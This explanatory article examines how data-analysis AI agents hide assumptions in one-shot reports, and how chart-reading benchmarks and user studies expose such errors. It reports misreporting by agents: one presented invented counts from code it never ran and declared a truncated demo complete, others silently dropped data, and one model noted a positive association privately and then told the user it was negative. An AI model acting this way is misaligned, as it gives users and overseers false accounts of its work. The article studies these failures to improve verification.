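# One-shot reports and staged work in AI data analysis: how agents hide assumptions and how they can expose them

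## What data-analysis agents deliver and why analysis proceeds in rounds

A data-analysis agent is a language model that repeatedly writes code, runs it on a dataset, reads the output and decides what to do next. The user supplies a file or database connection and asks for something in ordinary language, such as how this quarter's revenue compares with last quarter's. The agent then does work that used to require a programmer or statistician. The model alone only produces text. It becomes an agent through its harness, which consists of the instructions, tools and interface around it, including a place to run code.

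A data-analysis agent can deliver its work as a one-shot report or a staged analysis. A one-shot report is a complete analysis, with code, charts and conclusions, that arrives at the end of one uninterrupted run. In a staged analysis, the agent does the work in parts, with stopping points between them where it shows the user what it has and waits. Users are still responsible for steering, which means moving the agent towards the analysis they want, and verification, which means finding out whether its work is right. With a one-shot report, they usually can't do either until the end.

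### From request to report

*Data Analysis in the Era of Generative AI* (Inala, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the loop with a small example, using the version of ChatGPT current at the time. The dataset lists carbon dioxide emissions and electricity generation for 20 countries from 2000 to 2020. The user wants to see how the share of electricity from renewable sources changed in the five countries with the highest emissions. ChatGPT loads the table, identifies what the columns contain, divides the request into subtasks, and writes and runs code for them to produce a chart.

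The table has no column for the renewable share, so the code has to create one by dividing renewable generation by the sum of fossil, nuclear and renewable generation. For Australia in 2000, this gives 17.11 / (181.05 + 0 + 17.11), or about 8.6%. The code also has to rank the countries by emissions, keep five of them and draw a line for each.

Each run of code produces output, such as a table, a number or an error message, which the model uses to write the next piece of code. An agent can therefore repair a failed command without help. Once the model judges that it has met the request, it summarizes the results. Later products follow much the same sequence. *Fully Reimagined* (Sharma, Kolla and Soloducho, 2025) describes an agent that makes a plan, executes the code, reasons about the results and presents its findings. The agent works inside Google Colab, an online notebook that combines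 code, output and text.

The electricity example also contains a choice that neither the data nor the request settles. "Highest emissions" could refer to the latest year, an average or the total over two decades. The table has no emissions figure for the United States in 2020, so code that ranked countries by that year alone would normally drop one of the world's largest emitters, and the chart would still look normal. Such a choice is an assumption, as is deciding what a zero means or which rows count. Once the agent makes an assumption, it becomes part of the analysis state (the data versions, definitions, filters and results in force at that point), and later steps build on it.

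### The coffee survey

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators* that developers have focused too much on agents that finish a task in one go. One of the paper's five cases concerns data analysis. The paper later appeared in the Findings of ACL 2026 as *Scaling Collaborative Effort with Agents*.

A data scientist uses the agent in Google Colab to analyze a coffee survey and inform business decisions. The agent plans and carries out a series of automated steps, then presents a full report with hundreds of lines of code, visualizations and a summary. This is technically what the data scientist requested, but the report is hard to digest, and the data scientist does not notice that some of its assumptions are wrong. Because it is unclear how the agent reached its conclusions, the data scientist also struggles to ask useful follow-up questions,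 and so overlooks patterns in regional coffee preferences and anomalies in pricing.

This is an illustrative case, not an experiment. The paper asks readers to "consider" a data scientist, but it includes no transcript, error count or description of the wrong assumptions. The case illustrates one way of failing but cannot establish how often real users fail this way. The paper's separate experiments use language models to simulate users on tasks such as travel planning.

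Shen and colleagues draw three contrasts from the coffee case. One is that current agents generate full reports with complex code and visuals, whereas an ideal agent would allow iterative exploration. With the coffee survey, such an agent might first show who answered and how the prices are distributed, then let the data scientist react before going further.

An ideal agent would also be more transparent than current agents, which present conclusions without showing the process behind them. It would expose its assumptions and reasoning steps gradually. The coffee report already contained its code, so a patient reader could have found many of its assumptions, but the data scientist never had a manageable amount to inspect while corrections were still easy to make.

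Current agents treat the user's goals as fixed, while an ideal agent would support goal refinement, which means changing or sharpening the question as results come in.

The description does not fit all current agents equally well. When Google announced the upgraded Colab agent in May 2025, it promised that users could give feedback and redirect the work while a plan was running. That weakens the claim that such agents leave no room for intervention. The feature would have been less help to the data scientist in the example, who would have had to notice a questionable step while it was running and know that it deserved an interruption.

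### Why the first request is incomplete

The contrast about static goals rests on a more general argument. Shen and colleagues argue that agents treat the user's first description of a task as a full account of what the user needs, which it rarely is. They give two reasons.

One reason analysis proceeds in rounds is that people revise their goals as they see results, learn more, or run into constraints. The paper's example is a client who has recently bought a first home and had a first child. The client gives an agent basic information about income and goals and receives a comprehensive financial plan. After talking to colleagues, the client realizes that the original description of those goals, and of how much risk the household could bear, was wrong. Similarly, the data scientist with the coffee survey might have asked entirely different questions after some early exploration.

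Analysis also proceeds in rounds because a user's first request is often narrower than what they want. A tourist who asks for a seven-day itinerary in Rome also wants to know what is worth seeing and why. A café owner who asks for the average price of a cup may be wondering whether to charge more.

The café owner already has the larger purpose in mind, so an agent could bring it out with a question at the start. The financial client's goal changed in a later conversation, so no opening question could have revealed the new one. Inala and colleagues conclude that users need to stay involved throughout a data analysis because the full specification of the task is usually unknown at the beginning.

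Some requests are already complete. A company that has agreed on a definition of revenue and wants the same monthly table as before has little left to discover about its question. The argument is strongest when the user starts with an unfamiliar dataset and a loose purpose.

### Exploration as a cycle

Statisticians were making a version of this argument long before language models existed. Exploratory data analysis is the first examination of a dataset, meant to build understanding and find questions worth asking. Its best-known advocate, the American statistician John Tukey, described it in *We need both exploratory and confirmatory* (1980) as an attitude, a flexibility and a reliance on display, rather than a bundle of techniques. He wrote, "Finding the question is often more important than finding the answer."

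O'Reilly's *Exploratory Data Analysis*, a chapter from a textbook on R programming, describes the method as a cycle. The analyst asks questions about the data, looks for answers by visualizing, transforming and modeling it, and uses the results to refine those questions or ask new ones. Some ideas work out and others are dead ends.

Suppose an analyst opens a coffee survey to find out what people usually pay for a cup. A histogram shows a large group at zero. These people may get free coffee at work, or they may have skipped the question. If they skipped it, the analyst should leave them out of the average. If many of them drink free coffee at work, the business might care more about selling to offices than about the price of a cup. That idea could hardly have been in the original request, because it came from looking at the histogram.

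An analyst may also have to go back to an earlier step. Inala and colleagues give the example of an analyst who sees from a chart that data are missing and has to return to collection or cleaning. An agent can go through many such rounds within a single run, reading each output and adjusting its code, but in a one-shot run the user takes no part in them. The user sees an odd bar in a chart, if at all, only after the agent has decided what it means.

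*Exploratory Analysis and Its Malcontents*, a comment in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, quotes a passage in which Tukey and his co-author Wilk asked for convenient interaction between people and intermediate results. They also wanted the outputs at every stage to match the capabilities of the people who use them, and the coffee report meets neither requirement.

Tukey did not want exploration to replace confirmatory analysis, which tests a question the analyst has fixed beforehand, as the title of the 1980 article indicates. In Tukey's view, important questions can demand the most careful confirmatory planning, and confirmatory work is easier to computerize than exploration. It suits an uninterrupted run when the user has already settled the question, the definitions and the rows to include. A pause then adds delay and may do harm, because changing the question after seeing the results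 undermines the test.

### When a correct answer still fails the user

The data scientist's trouble might remain even if every assumption in the coffee report were right. In *Tukey, Design Thinking, and Better Questions*, Peng (2019) returns to probably the most famous line of a 1962 paper by Tukey. Tukey wrote that an approximate answer to the right question, "which is often vague", is far better than an exact answer to the wrong question, which can always be made precise.

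To write code, an agent has to turn a request like "help me understand this survey" into a specific calculation, such as the mean price by region. It can compute that mean correctly even if regional means weren't worth computing, and an ordinary check of the code would not reveal the problem.

A further difficulty arises when the user wants to understand the data. Decisions raise questions that a report did not anticipate. For example, if the regional differences are real, do they hold among younger customers, and does each region have enough respondents to tell? People who have worked through the data have some sense of which questions it can answer, which a reader who has received only the conclusions may lack.

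Shen and colleagues make the same point with the example of a high school student who asks a language model for help with mathematics homework. The student completes the assignment using step-by-step answers, but does poorly on later assessments because they didn't really understand the material. Shen and colleagues argue that when goals evolve, a partial result that shows users how well they understand the matter so far can be much more valuable than a polished final product. They therefore propose judging agents partly by how much more useful they become as users put in more effort.

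The comparison with a student doesn't fit every user. Homework is meant to help the student learn, but a manager who needs one figure for a meeting may not want to learn anything about the dataset, and a correct figure is enough. Managers relied on other people's reports long before agents wrote them. The data scientist in the coffee case, however, wanted to understand the survey and base business decisions on it, and a correct report could leave much of that undone.

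### What the products deliver in late 2026

The main products still tend to take a request all the way to a finished result, although they now give users more ways to intervene than the coffee case suggests.

Google released its Data Science Agent to Colab users in March 2025, promising complete, working notebooks from simple descriptions in natural language (*Data Science Agent in Colab*). That June, Sharma, Mew and Soloducho (2025) announced in *Supercharge your notebooks* that an upgraded agent was available to everyone. It plans, runs code and presents findings by itself, while accepting feedback along the way. Google has since added an optional Learn Mode, which Shumway and LaPresta (2026) describe in *Introducing Learn Mode* as a coding tutor that gives step-by-step guidance instead of writing the code, so it is more suited to learning programming than to exploring a dataset. In Colab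 Enterprise, the version for organizations, the agent works in smaller steps, and the user can accept the code it proposes, accept and run it, or cancel it (Google Cloud, *Use the Data Science Agent*).

OpenAI introduced a Data agent for ChatGPT Work, its product for longer tasks, on September 10, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Now everyone can put data to work* (2026), the agent connects to company data, investigates what changed and builds interactive dashboards. OpenAI also lists reports, charts, notebooks and recommendations among its outputs and promises to keep the evidence visible. The agent can use a company's own metric definitions, which settles some assumptions before the run begins.

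Agents still usually give an answer first and discuss it afterwards. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work for data teams* (2026) recommends Work for jobs with several steps that end in "a finished file for you to review". Users can follow along, steer the agent during the run or come back when the result is ready, but they remain responsible for validating it. OpenAI's *Using the Data plugin in ChatGPT Work and Codex* advises them to check the source, time period, filters and metric definition before relying on a result.

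An agent can report uncertainty in a finished file. In a demonstration with fictional company data, Work found that one table listed retail packaging as the constraint on production, while another gave it a green status and zero risk. Work reported the contradiction without resolving it. However, the prompt included instructions to flag conflicting statuses and avoid unsupported claims about causes, so the example is weaker evidence of how the agent would handle a casual request.

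Databricks, a data platform company, comes closer to staged work with its agent Genie Code. Databricks' *Use Genie Code for data science* notes that the agent often pauses for input. On complex tasks, it may draft a plan and ask clarifying questions, and it may later ask the user to review the existing work and choose "Continue" or "Reject". It writes its code in notebook cells, with text explaining the process and findings. Posit, which makes software for data scientists, has its agents respond more briefly and ask for more input during exploratory work.

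Some pauses give the user no say in the analysis. Genie Code also needs permission for individual actions such as running code. Databricks' *Genie Code* explains that an AI classifier grants this permission by default, although users can approve each action themselves instead. The classifier is meant to block actions that go beyond the request. Code that stays within the request can still count the wrong rows, and a user who clicks "Allow" may be agreeing only to let it run.

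## How wrong assumptions get into a finished report

A wrong assumption rarely produces an error message. The code runs and produces a plausible chart, and the agent moves on. In *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define a silent failure as one where the agent finishes without an explicit error but its output is wrong or incomplete. Even when code crashes, they note, the error message often describes a later symptom and gives little clue to the step that caused it. An agent that is good at repairing crashes can therefore still be poor at finding its own bad assumptions.

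### Two readings of a zero

Suppose a survey asks five customers in each of two regions how much they spent last month. Customers in North answer 10, 12, 14, 0 and 0, and customers in South answer 9, 9, 10, 10 and 7. The user wants to know which region spends more per customer.

If the zeros are real, North's mean is 36 / 5 = 7.2 and South's is 45 / 5 = 9, so South leads. If the zeros mean "no answer", the agent should leave those two people out, which raises North's mean to 36 / 3 = 12 and puts North ahead. If one person spent nothing and the other skipped the question, North's mean is 36 / 4 = 9 and the regions tie.

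| Meaning of North's two zeros | Mean in North | Mean in South | Higher mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both people spent nothing | 7.2 | 9 | South |
| One spent nothing, one gave no answer | 9 | 9 | Tie |
| Neither gave an answer | 12 | 9 | North |

One agent might report that customers in South spend 25% more than customers in North, while another, using the same table, reports that customers in North spend a third more than customers in South. Both reports can have correct arithmetic, working code and a clear bar chart. They differ in whether they treat a zero as no spending or as a skipped question, and running the code again would only repeat that assumption. Finding out which reading is right requires information from outside the table, such as the questionnaire or how the survey software stored skipped questions.

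### Where agents make silent choices

Besides deciding what values mean, an agent has to clean the data, join tables, define the metric, choose whom or what to include, and pick a method. These choices overlap. For example, dropping North's zeros is a decision about both what the zeros mean and whom to include. Tests of recent models and agents have found failures in each of these types of choice.

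An error similar to the zero problem occurred when Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, had GPT-6 Astra run a pilot experiment on other language models. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the agent set the token budget, which limits how much text a model can produce, too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then treated these missing results as real ones and presented them as a key finding about what the models could do.

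Data cleaning can go wrong when an agent accepts values that nobody measured. Posit (2026) describes patient data in which one study site had filled in its cholesterol values with estimates. On a scatterplot, those points fall exactly on a line. A careful analyst would investigate and mark them as missing. An agent that leaves them in makes the relationship look tighter than the measurements justify. Posit included faults like this in a test of current models, and the models mostly missed them.

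To join tables, an agent must work out which tables exist and how their rows correspond, which is hard in a spreadsheet where one block of cells mixes several kinds of thing. In *Walk Before You Run*, Yuan, Ranka and colleagues asked models to describe the structure of such workbooks before analyzing them. One workbook covered vehicle depots, the hubs they belonged to, and scenarios that changed the grouping. The correct description had five links between tables, and Claude Opus 4.6 listed one. Working from the raw files, the same model answered six of nine questions correctly. When the researchers supplied the correct description, it answered all nine correctly. This suggests that the model had missed the other three because it misunderstood the structure, though the result comes from a single workbook.

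A metric's standard definition can be wrong for the data at hand. Another workbook from the same study came with a question about a company's earnings before interest and taxes. GPT-5.4 applied the general accounting rule and deducted depreciation and amortization, the yearly cost of assets wearing out or losing value. The workbook already included them in operating costs, so GPT-5.4 counted them twice. GPT's agent mode detected the double counting and chose the right answer.

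An agent can leave out data by accident. In *VIDEE*, Lee, Ji and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a collection of 2,000 news articles. To count the people and organizations mentioned, the agent joined all the articles into one long text and cut it off at a million characters. This left only 500 to 700 articles, and the agent gave no warning. Any claim it made about the whole collection was based on about a third of the articles at most.

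In another session, Lee and colleagues asked how the news sources differed in their coverage priorities. The agent assumed that certain topics existed, wrote its own list of keywords for them, and counted those keywords. A subject missing from the list could not appear in the results, however much the newspapers wrote about it. The agent could instead have used topic modeling techniques, which find groups of words that tend to occur together.

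Zhou and colleagues point out that a task rarely has a single correct analysis, and two analysts might reasonably differ. When Lee and colleagues repeated the same request three times, the agent built three fundamentally different analyses, with different tools and metrics. But it presented its chosen method as definitive, without mentioning limitations or alternatives. Someone who ran the request once would have had no reason to suspect that another run might give a different answer.

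### How errors accumulate

An analysis can easily involve eight such choices. If an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and the choices are independent, the chance that all eight are right is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. Roughly one report in three then contains at least one wrong choice. With 20 choices, the chance that all are right falls to 36%. Raising the accuracy of each choice to 99% raises the chance for eight choices to 92%.

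The 66% figure assumes that errors are independent, meaning that an error in one choice makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. In practice, errors tend to occur together. An agent that takes North's zeros for real spending will probably also count those two people as customers and include them in the sample size. When errors cluster in the same reports, more of the other reports are entirely right. With eight choices that are each right 95% of the time, the share of fully correct reports could range from 60%, if no two errors ever fall in the same report, to 95%, if they always fall together. The 66% figure is therefore near the low end. But when errors cluster, the bad reports contain several errors that are consistent with one another, so a chart, a table and a summary based on the same misreading will look like three separate pieces of evidence for it.

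The calculation also treats every error as equally serious. In the spending survey, the meaning of a zero affects which region has the higher mean but not which has the higher median. Counting the zeros, the median is 10 in North and 9 in South. Leaving them out raises North's median to 12, and North still leads. Finding out which assumptions deserve attention requires measuring how much each one changes the answer.

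The 95% figure is also not a measured rate. Agents can do very well on questions with a known answer. Yuan and colleagues cite OpenAI's result that the ChatGPT agent scored 89.9% on DSBench, a set of data-analysis tasks drawn from competitions, against a human baseline of 64.1%. That score measures only final answers, not how many choices each task involved or how often the agent made a wrong choice that didn't affect the answer. Someone had also already fixed the question and the answer for each task.

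### Whether models notice a surprising chart

The arithmetic also leaves out the possibility that the agent corrects its mistakes. An agent that notices a strange chart could catch a bad assumption before it reaches the report. Posit's developers built BluffBench to test whether language models notice when a chart contradicts what they expect.

*When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see* (Couch and Altman, 2025) describes an experiment with mtcars, a small dataset about cars that comes with the programming language R and appears in many tutorials. More powerful cars normally get fewer miles per gallon. Couch and Altman secretly reversed this relationship by replacing each car's horsepower with the highest horsepower in the dataset minus its own. They then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to plot the data and describe what they saw. All three reported that fuel efficiency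 fell as horsepower rose, although the plots showed it rising.

The test had 11 altered versions of well-known datasets, and each model tried every one three times. Scores in this "mocked" condition were near 10%. A second set of 13 samples, the "intuitive" condition, was closer to ordinary work. The developers created data with variable names that suggested a relationship that was not there. In one sample, weekly study hours had almost no correlation with exam scores, except that students who studied for 20 to 25 hours did much better. The models scored between 50% and 65% on this set. Couch and Altman still found this discouraging, because a typical data scientist would be much more likely than not to spot the jump in scores.

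The models read plots well when they had no expectations about the data, so an inability to read plots does not explain the low scores. Altman and Couch (2026), in *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere*, report scores of 85% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 92% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 100% for GPT-5.2 in a baseline condition where the columns had neutral names such as x and y. Posit's developers described a simpler check in a June 2026 talk. They had the agent run code that drew a random number of points in a random color. The code drew three cyan points, and the agent correctly reported their number and color.

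### Attempted fixes

The developers then tried to make the models report what was in the charts. In one attempt, a second copy of the model, with no access to the conversation, described the chart while ignoring the axis labels. Its descriptions were fairly accurate, but the main model, which received them as text, usually questioned or ignored them. In one case, the second copy reported that larger diamonds were cheaper, as they were in the altered data, and the main model still wrote to the user that larger diamonds cost more.

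The developers also used prefilling, which means they wrote the beginning of the model's answer so that it would continue from words that appeared to be its own. The prefilled text stated the true relationship, but the model started a new line and contradicted it. Measured accuracy rose, but mostly because the scorer gave credit for the text the developers had inserted.

A private scratch pad, where the model could write notes that the user would not read, worked no better on the famous datasets. In the example from the talk, the model wrote in the scratch pad that the association was oddly positive, then told the user it was negative. Giving Claude Opus 4.5 extra room to reason did not help in the mocked condition either.

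The scratch pad did help with the more realistic samples. In the intuitive condition, telling the model to first describe only the visual pattern, as if it knew nothing about the subject, raised accuracy to 92%. Altman and Couch point out that designers can't tell an agent to ignore context all the time, because analysis often depends on knowing what the columns mean. The agent has to use that knowledge and still revise its expectations when the chart contradicts them.

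In the talk, Posit's developers suggested that the models were more concerned with appearing to move an analysis forward than with being correct. BluffBench records what models report but cannot establish why they report it. It does show that the wording of a description reveals little about whether it is correct. The developers showed three descriptions, all by the same model, of a chart plotting tree height against circumference. The points formed a parabola, but only one description identified it. All three were similar in length and tone, so a reader without the chart could not have told which was correct.

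### The jump in 2026

The fixes had not solved the problem, but newer models did much better. Couch and Altman (2026) report in *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots* that the best score in the mocked condition rose from 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, to 33% for GPT-5.2 that December. The first scores above 50% came in mid-2026, with Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which reached 67%. Claude Fable 5 scored 73% in June. Most of its misses occurred when a biology safety filter passed the request to Opus 4.8, so 73% probably understates Fable 5's own ability.

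The harness, meaning the tools and instructions around the model, matters too. Couch and Altman compared Posit Assistant with the bare setup used in BluffBench, which gives the model one charting tool and no standing instructions. Posit Assistant's instructions strongly emphasize correctness and sound statistics. In the intuitive condition, it did better than the bare setup with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and about the same with the smaller Haiku 4.5. Posit was testing its own product, and the developers attribute the gain to "some confluence of factors" in the instructions without isolating which ones. Still, both setups used the same models, so some of the difference between a careful and a careless agent seems to come from outside the model.

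High scores on BluffBench may overstate how accurately an agent describes charts in real work. In the test, the model has to describe the chart immediately, in a short and tidy conversation, whereas an agent may draw its charts hundreds of turns into a session. The test has also been public since 2025, so newer models may have seen it in training or recognized that they were being tested.

Posit released a harder and more realistic successor, bluffbench2, in July 2026. The agent works in a setup much like a commercial coding agent's, including the automatic reminders and other clutter that such products add to a user's messages. After the agent makes a few unrelated charts and tables, the user asks for a chart that contains a subtle fault that could occur in real data. For example, a sensor may have stuck at one value, or two columns may have been swapped. Other faults come from bad joins,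 mixed units, or repeated measurements that look like separate cases. Several of the silent choices described above would produce faults like these in a chart.

An agent gets a full point if it mentions the fault unprompted and half a point if it mentions it only when the user asks what it sees. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest, at 16%.

Posit has changed both its test and its explanation. The models no longer seem to be misled when a chart conflicts with their expectations, even in longer and messier conversations. Posit now thinks they cannot see the faults well enough, because models consistently reported the same kinds of fault once the developers made them slightly more obvious. The scoring supports this explanation, since a model that saw a fault but did not mention it could have earned half a point when the user asked about the chart, and few did.

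Adding a trend line appears to make matters worse. Models sometimes fitted one that nobody had requested, and they were then much less likely to notice the fault. Fitting a straight line means assuming that the relationship is linear, and the line draws attention away from the individual points.

Posit chose faults near the limit of what models can see, so a score of 16% does not mean that agents miss 84% of the problems in ordinary data. The company expects an attentive analyst to excel at the test, but its post gives no human score. The results also predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Still, they suggest that having an agent look at its own chart is a weak safeguard against small faults. A small fault in a chart can come from a large error in the data. For example, swapping two columns may barely change a scatter plot but make every sentence about those columns wrong.

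### Results from code that had not run

All the failures so far began with real calculations, but Lee and colleagues also found reports with no calculation behind them. Their audit was a preliminary experiment for VIDEE, a system that lets people supervise agents as they analyze text. They ran ten sessions of Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the 2,000 news articles. Four sessions involved individual tasks, such as finding the most-mentioned people. The other six covered two requests, run three times each, that both required a pipeline, in which each step uses the results of the one before.

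In three of the six pipeline sessions, the agent wrote code, did not run it, and presented findings as if it had. One status report listed 156 mentions of Anthony Fauci and 132 of Kamala Harris, both numbers the agent had made up. Lee and colleagues observed that the reports looked professional and were easy to read, which made them more misleading. In another instance, the agent was running out of room in its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. It replaced the full analysis with the output of a demonstration script it had written, which processed only 50 articles, and declared the task complete.

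These failures are easier to detect than a misread zero, if someone checks. A reader could catch an invented count by running the code, or by looking through a log of what the agent executed and finding that no step produced the count, but neither check would reveal a misread zero.

The 2025 audit shows that an agent can deliver a convincing report on work it has not done, but not how often current agents do so. Three cases out of six are too few to estimate a rate, and models have improved greatly since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers also graded the sessions themselves, and they were building a system meant to address the problems they found. Their scores varied with the task. On a scale from 1 to 10, they gave the agent 8.8 for finding the most-mentioned people, but between 3.1 and 6.3 for the three attempts to "analyze media bias", a request that leaves almost every decision to the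 agent.

### First attempts on real work

Epoch AI has more recent evidence from agents working on its own staff's tasks. The October 2026 round, which produced the mistake with the token budget, tested six models on 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the standards that Epoch applies to its employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Agents did better on clearly defined work, including coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work that required judgment. Epoch dropped a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and it now partly automates that step.

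In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. None met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, which was 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

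An analyst exploring the data would go back and revise the assumptions made before seeing any results, but an agent that stops at its first attempt leaves them in the report. Trouble picking out key findings can also harm a one-shot report, even when every number in it is correct. In the spending survey, the most useful finding might be that two of North's five customers have an unexplained zero, and an agent could easily leave that out and report the regional means instead.

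Epoch's scores don't show how many reports contain a wrong assumption, because Epoch did not count wrong assumptions and its tasks ranged well beyond data analysis. However, the November test casts doubt on asking an agent to review its own report, because the models chose their own work even when shown better work by a human.

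## Why readers miss errors and struggle to ask follow-up questions

A reader can't question a choice without knowing that the agent made it. Suppose a manager reads in a finished report that customers in South spend 25% more than customers in North. The manager may ask whether the gap holds among younger customers, or whether it has grown since last year. The agent can answer both questions while still counting North's two zeros as real spending. Asking about the zeros could lead to the opposite result, but the report gives only each region's mean, so the manager doesn't know they exist.

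### Choices the reader cannot see

In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) had 20 people with no background in data analysis make and interpret charts with ChatGPT, in 60 sessions. Two participants working on film budgets and earnings received line charts that looked almost identical in design but showed opposite trends. ChatGPT had averaged the films' figures for each year in one chart and added them up in the other, without disclosing the choice.

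Mean and total film budgets can move in opposite directions, even when both are calculated correctly. If 10 films cost an average of $50 million one year and 20 films cost an average of $40 million some years later, the mean budget has fallen by 20% while total spending has risen from $500 million to $800 million. A reader who sees only a rising line on a chart has no reason to ask whether it shows a total.

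One of these two participants had doubts about ChatGPT's more complicated graphs, but neither tried to check the data. Across all 60 sessions, participants tried to check the data three times and tried to tidy up a cluttered chart, where they could see the problem, 16 times.

ChatGPT also supplied many of the follow-up questions. It offered suggestions in 157 of its 174 responses, and 12 of the 20 participants copied at least one into a prompt. Users can follow such suggestions without examining the choices behind the analysis, for example by requesting another chart of the same totals without questioning the use of totals.

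The researchers then gave the 60 opening prompts to Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both drew better charts than ChatGPT, but Claude often left out data without disclosing it, including cars listed with zero horsepower and genres with very few films. Leaving them out may have been right. But several of the original participants had trusted ChatGPT because its charts looked clear, so better-looking charts could make readers less likely to ask what is missing.

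People seem to have more trouble noticing omissions than other errors. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how well people spot errors in the reasoning a model gives for its answers. Participants missed the error and still reported high trust or agreement in 35% to 42% of cases when the reasoning left something out, compared with 9% to 14% when it contained contradictions or invented statements. The test did not involve data analysis, but the difference makes sense there too, because a reader can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences in a report but has to know what should be there to find an omission.

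### How analysts check an AI's work

Professional analysts check more than the novices did, and they know more about what can go wrong. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) watched 22 professional analysts examine analyses by Code Interpreter, an early OpenAI tool that ran code on uploaded data. Most of the analyses contained an error. The analysts had a detailed description of the goal, the AI's explanation and code, and every intermediate table, but they could not ask the AI questions.

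The analysts checked the AI's work in two ways. In procedure-oriented checks, they followed its explanation and code to see what it had done. In data-oriented checks, they looked mainly at the tables to see whether the data made sense. They started with the procedure in 41 of 52 checks. On 31 occasions, an analyst noticed a possible problem but wasn't yet sure of it. The analyst examined the data next on 17 of those occasions, and on 13 of the 17 had been following the procedure until then.

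Analysts often turned to the data because something already looked wrong. They can miss a hidden assumption this way, because the procedure can still look reasonable.

Following the AI's procedure worked well for finding errors when a step was wrong or missing. Two analysts read the explanation of a flight analysis and saw that the AI had filtered the data in the wrong order. In another task, one of them worked out on their own how to find the cheapest time of day to fly, compared their method with the AI's steps, and realized that the AI had not calculated an average it needed.

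An analyst found a different kind of error by looking through the tables. When asked for the top five Nivea products, the AI had selected the brand "Nivea" but left out a separate brand called "Nivea Men". The code worked as intended, so reading it more carefully would not have revealed the second brand.

Looking at the data did not always help analysts catch errors. One question was how many items customers had bought in November and later returned. The AI counted units, although the goal was to count distinct products. One analyst went through the original data but used the AI's explanation and code to work out what answer to expect. Because that expectation came from the same misreading, the result matched and the analyst accepted it. Another analyst at first doubted the flight results, which were wrong, but became more confident in them after comparing them with the explanation and code.

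These are individual cases from a small study, so they can't establish which route catches more errors. Gu and colleagues also alerted participants to possible errors by giving them a practice task that contained one. Ordinary readers get no such warning and often have no intermediate tables to open.

### Too much material

Sometimes the information is there, but the reader cannot find it in time. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues, 2024) begins with a formative study, exploratory research done before designing a tool. Fifteen people who regularly analyzed data in Python used ChatGPT with Noteable, a plugin that ran ChatGPT's code in a notebook. They spent about an hour cleaning data, merging and plotting tables, looking for insights or training a model.

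The participants wrote 301 prompts. They used 106 to steer ChatGPT, including 36 to correct its assumptions, and another 57 to help verify its work. Participants could correct only the assumptions they noticed, so ChatGPT may have made many more wrong ones.

ChatGPT's responses averaged 24 lines of code and 134 words, and the longest ran to 152 lines and 717 words. With about 20 responses each, participants had roughly 480 lines of code and 2,700 words to get through in an hour. They tried to work out the assumptions from the code, often lost track of the conversation, and struggled to find and fix accumulated assumptions. They asked for an "undo button". Without one, a participant told ChatGPT to ignore its earlier cleaning steps and start again. Kazemitabaar and colleagues then tested two interfaces that let users edit assumptions.

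ChatGPT has changed a lot since that study, but long records of an agent's work are still hard to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser and shows its actions in screenshots. In one task, participants used it to find out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

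A shorter record can make errors harder to notice. The researchers gave 12 people finished answers with different kinds of summary. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they had a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process seemed reasonable. The flowchart was easier to read than the full record, but an outline of sensible steps can hide a mistake in carrying out one of them.

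### Missing information about choices

Even a reader with plenty of time may lack the information needed to find an error. One participant in the Grunde-McLaughlin study said, "We can only validate by the path they go through." An analyst could read every line of the code that averages North's spending and find no mention of the two other ways to interpret the zeros.

The agent may lack information too, often because the user doesn't yet know it matters. Chopra, Singha and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Using Conversational AI for Data Science*, observed 14 professional data scientists using a 2023 version of ChatGPT that could not open their files, so they had to describe the data or paste in samples. They spent 64% of their time preparing prompts and 27% adapting the code, which left less than a tenth for validating it. All 14 had to deal with assumptions they had not anticipated.

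One task used a column of emergency-call data that held a borough, an area code and a zip code, but some rows had no zip code. Participants typically had not discovered this, so they could not mention it to ChatGPT, which wrote code that worked only if every row was complete. The code crashed, which at least exposed the assumption.

In a follow-up survey of 98 data scientists who had used such tools, 59% found it tedious to work out what context a prompt needed. Checking the generated code seemed easy to 48% but not to 44%.

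Agents that can open files have removed part of this difficulty. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), agents analyzed the data from Card and Krueger's minimum wage study, and 94% of them inspected the data in the first tenth of their work. An agent can find missing zip codes this way without help, but it may still be unable to tell whether a zero means a missing answer. Chopra and colleagues give the meaning of a zero as an example of knowledge that users find laborious to convey.

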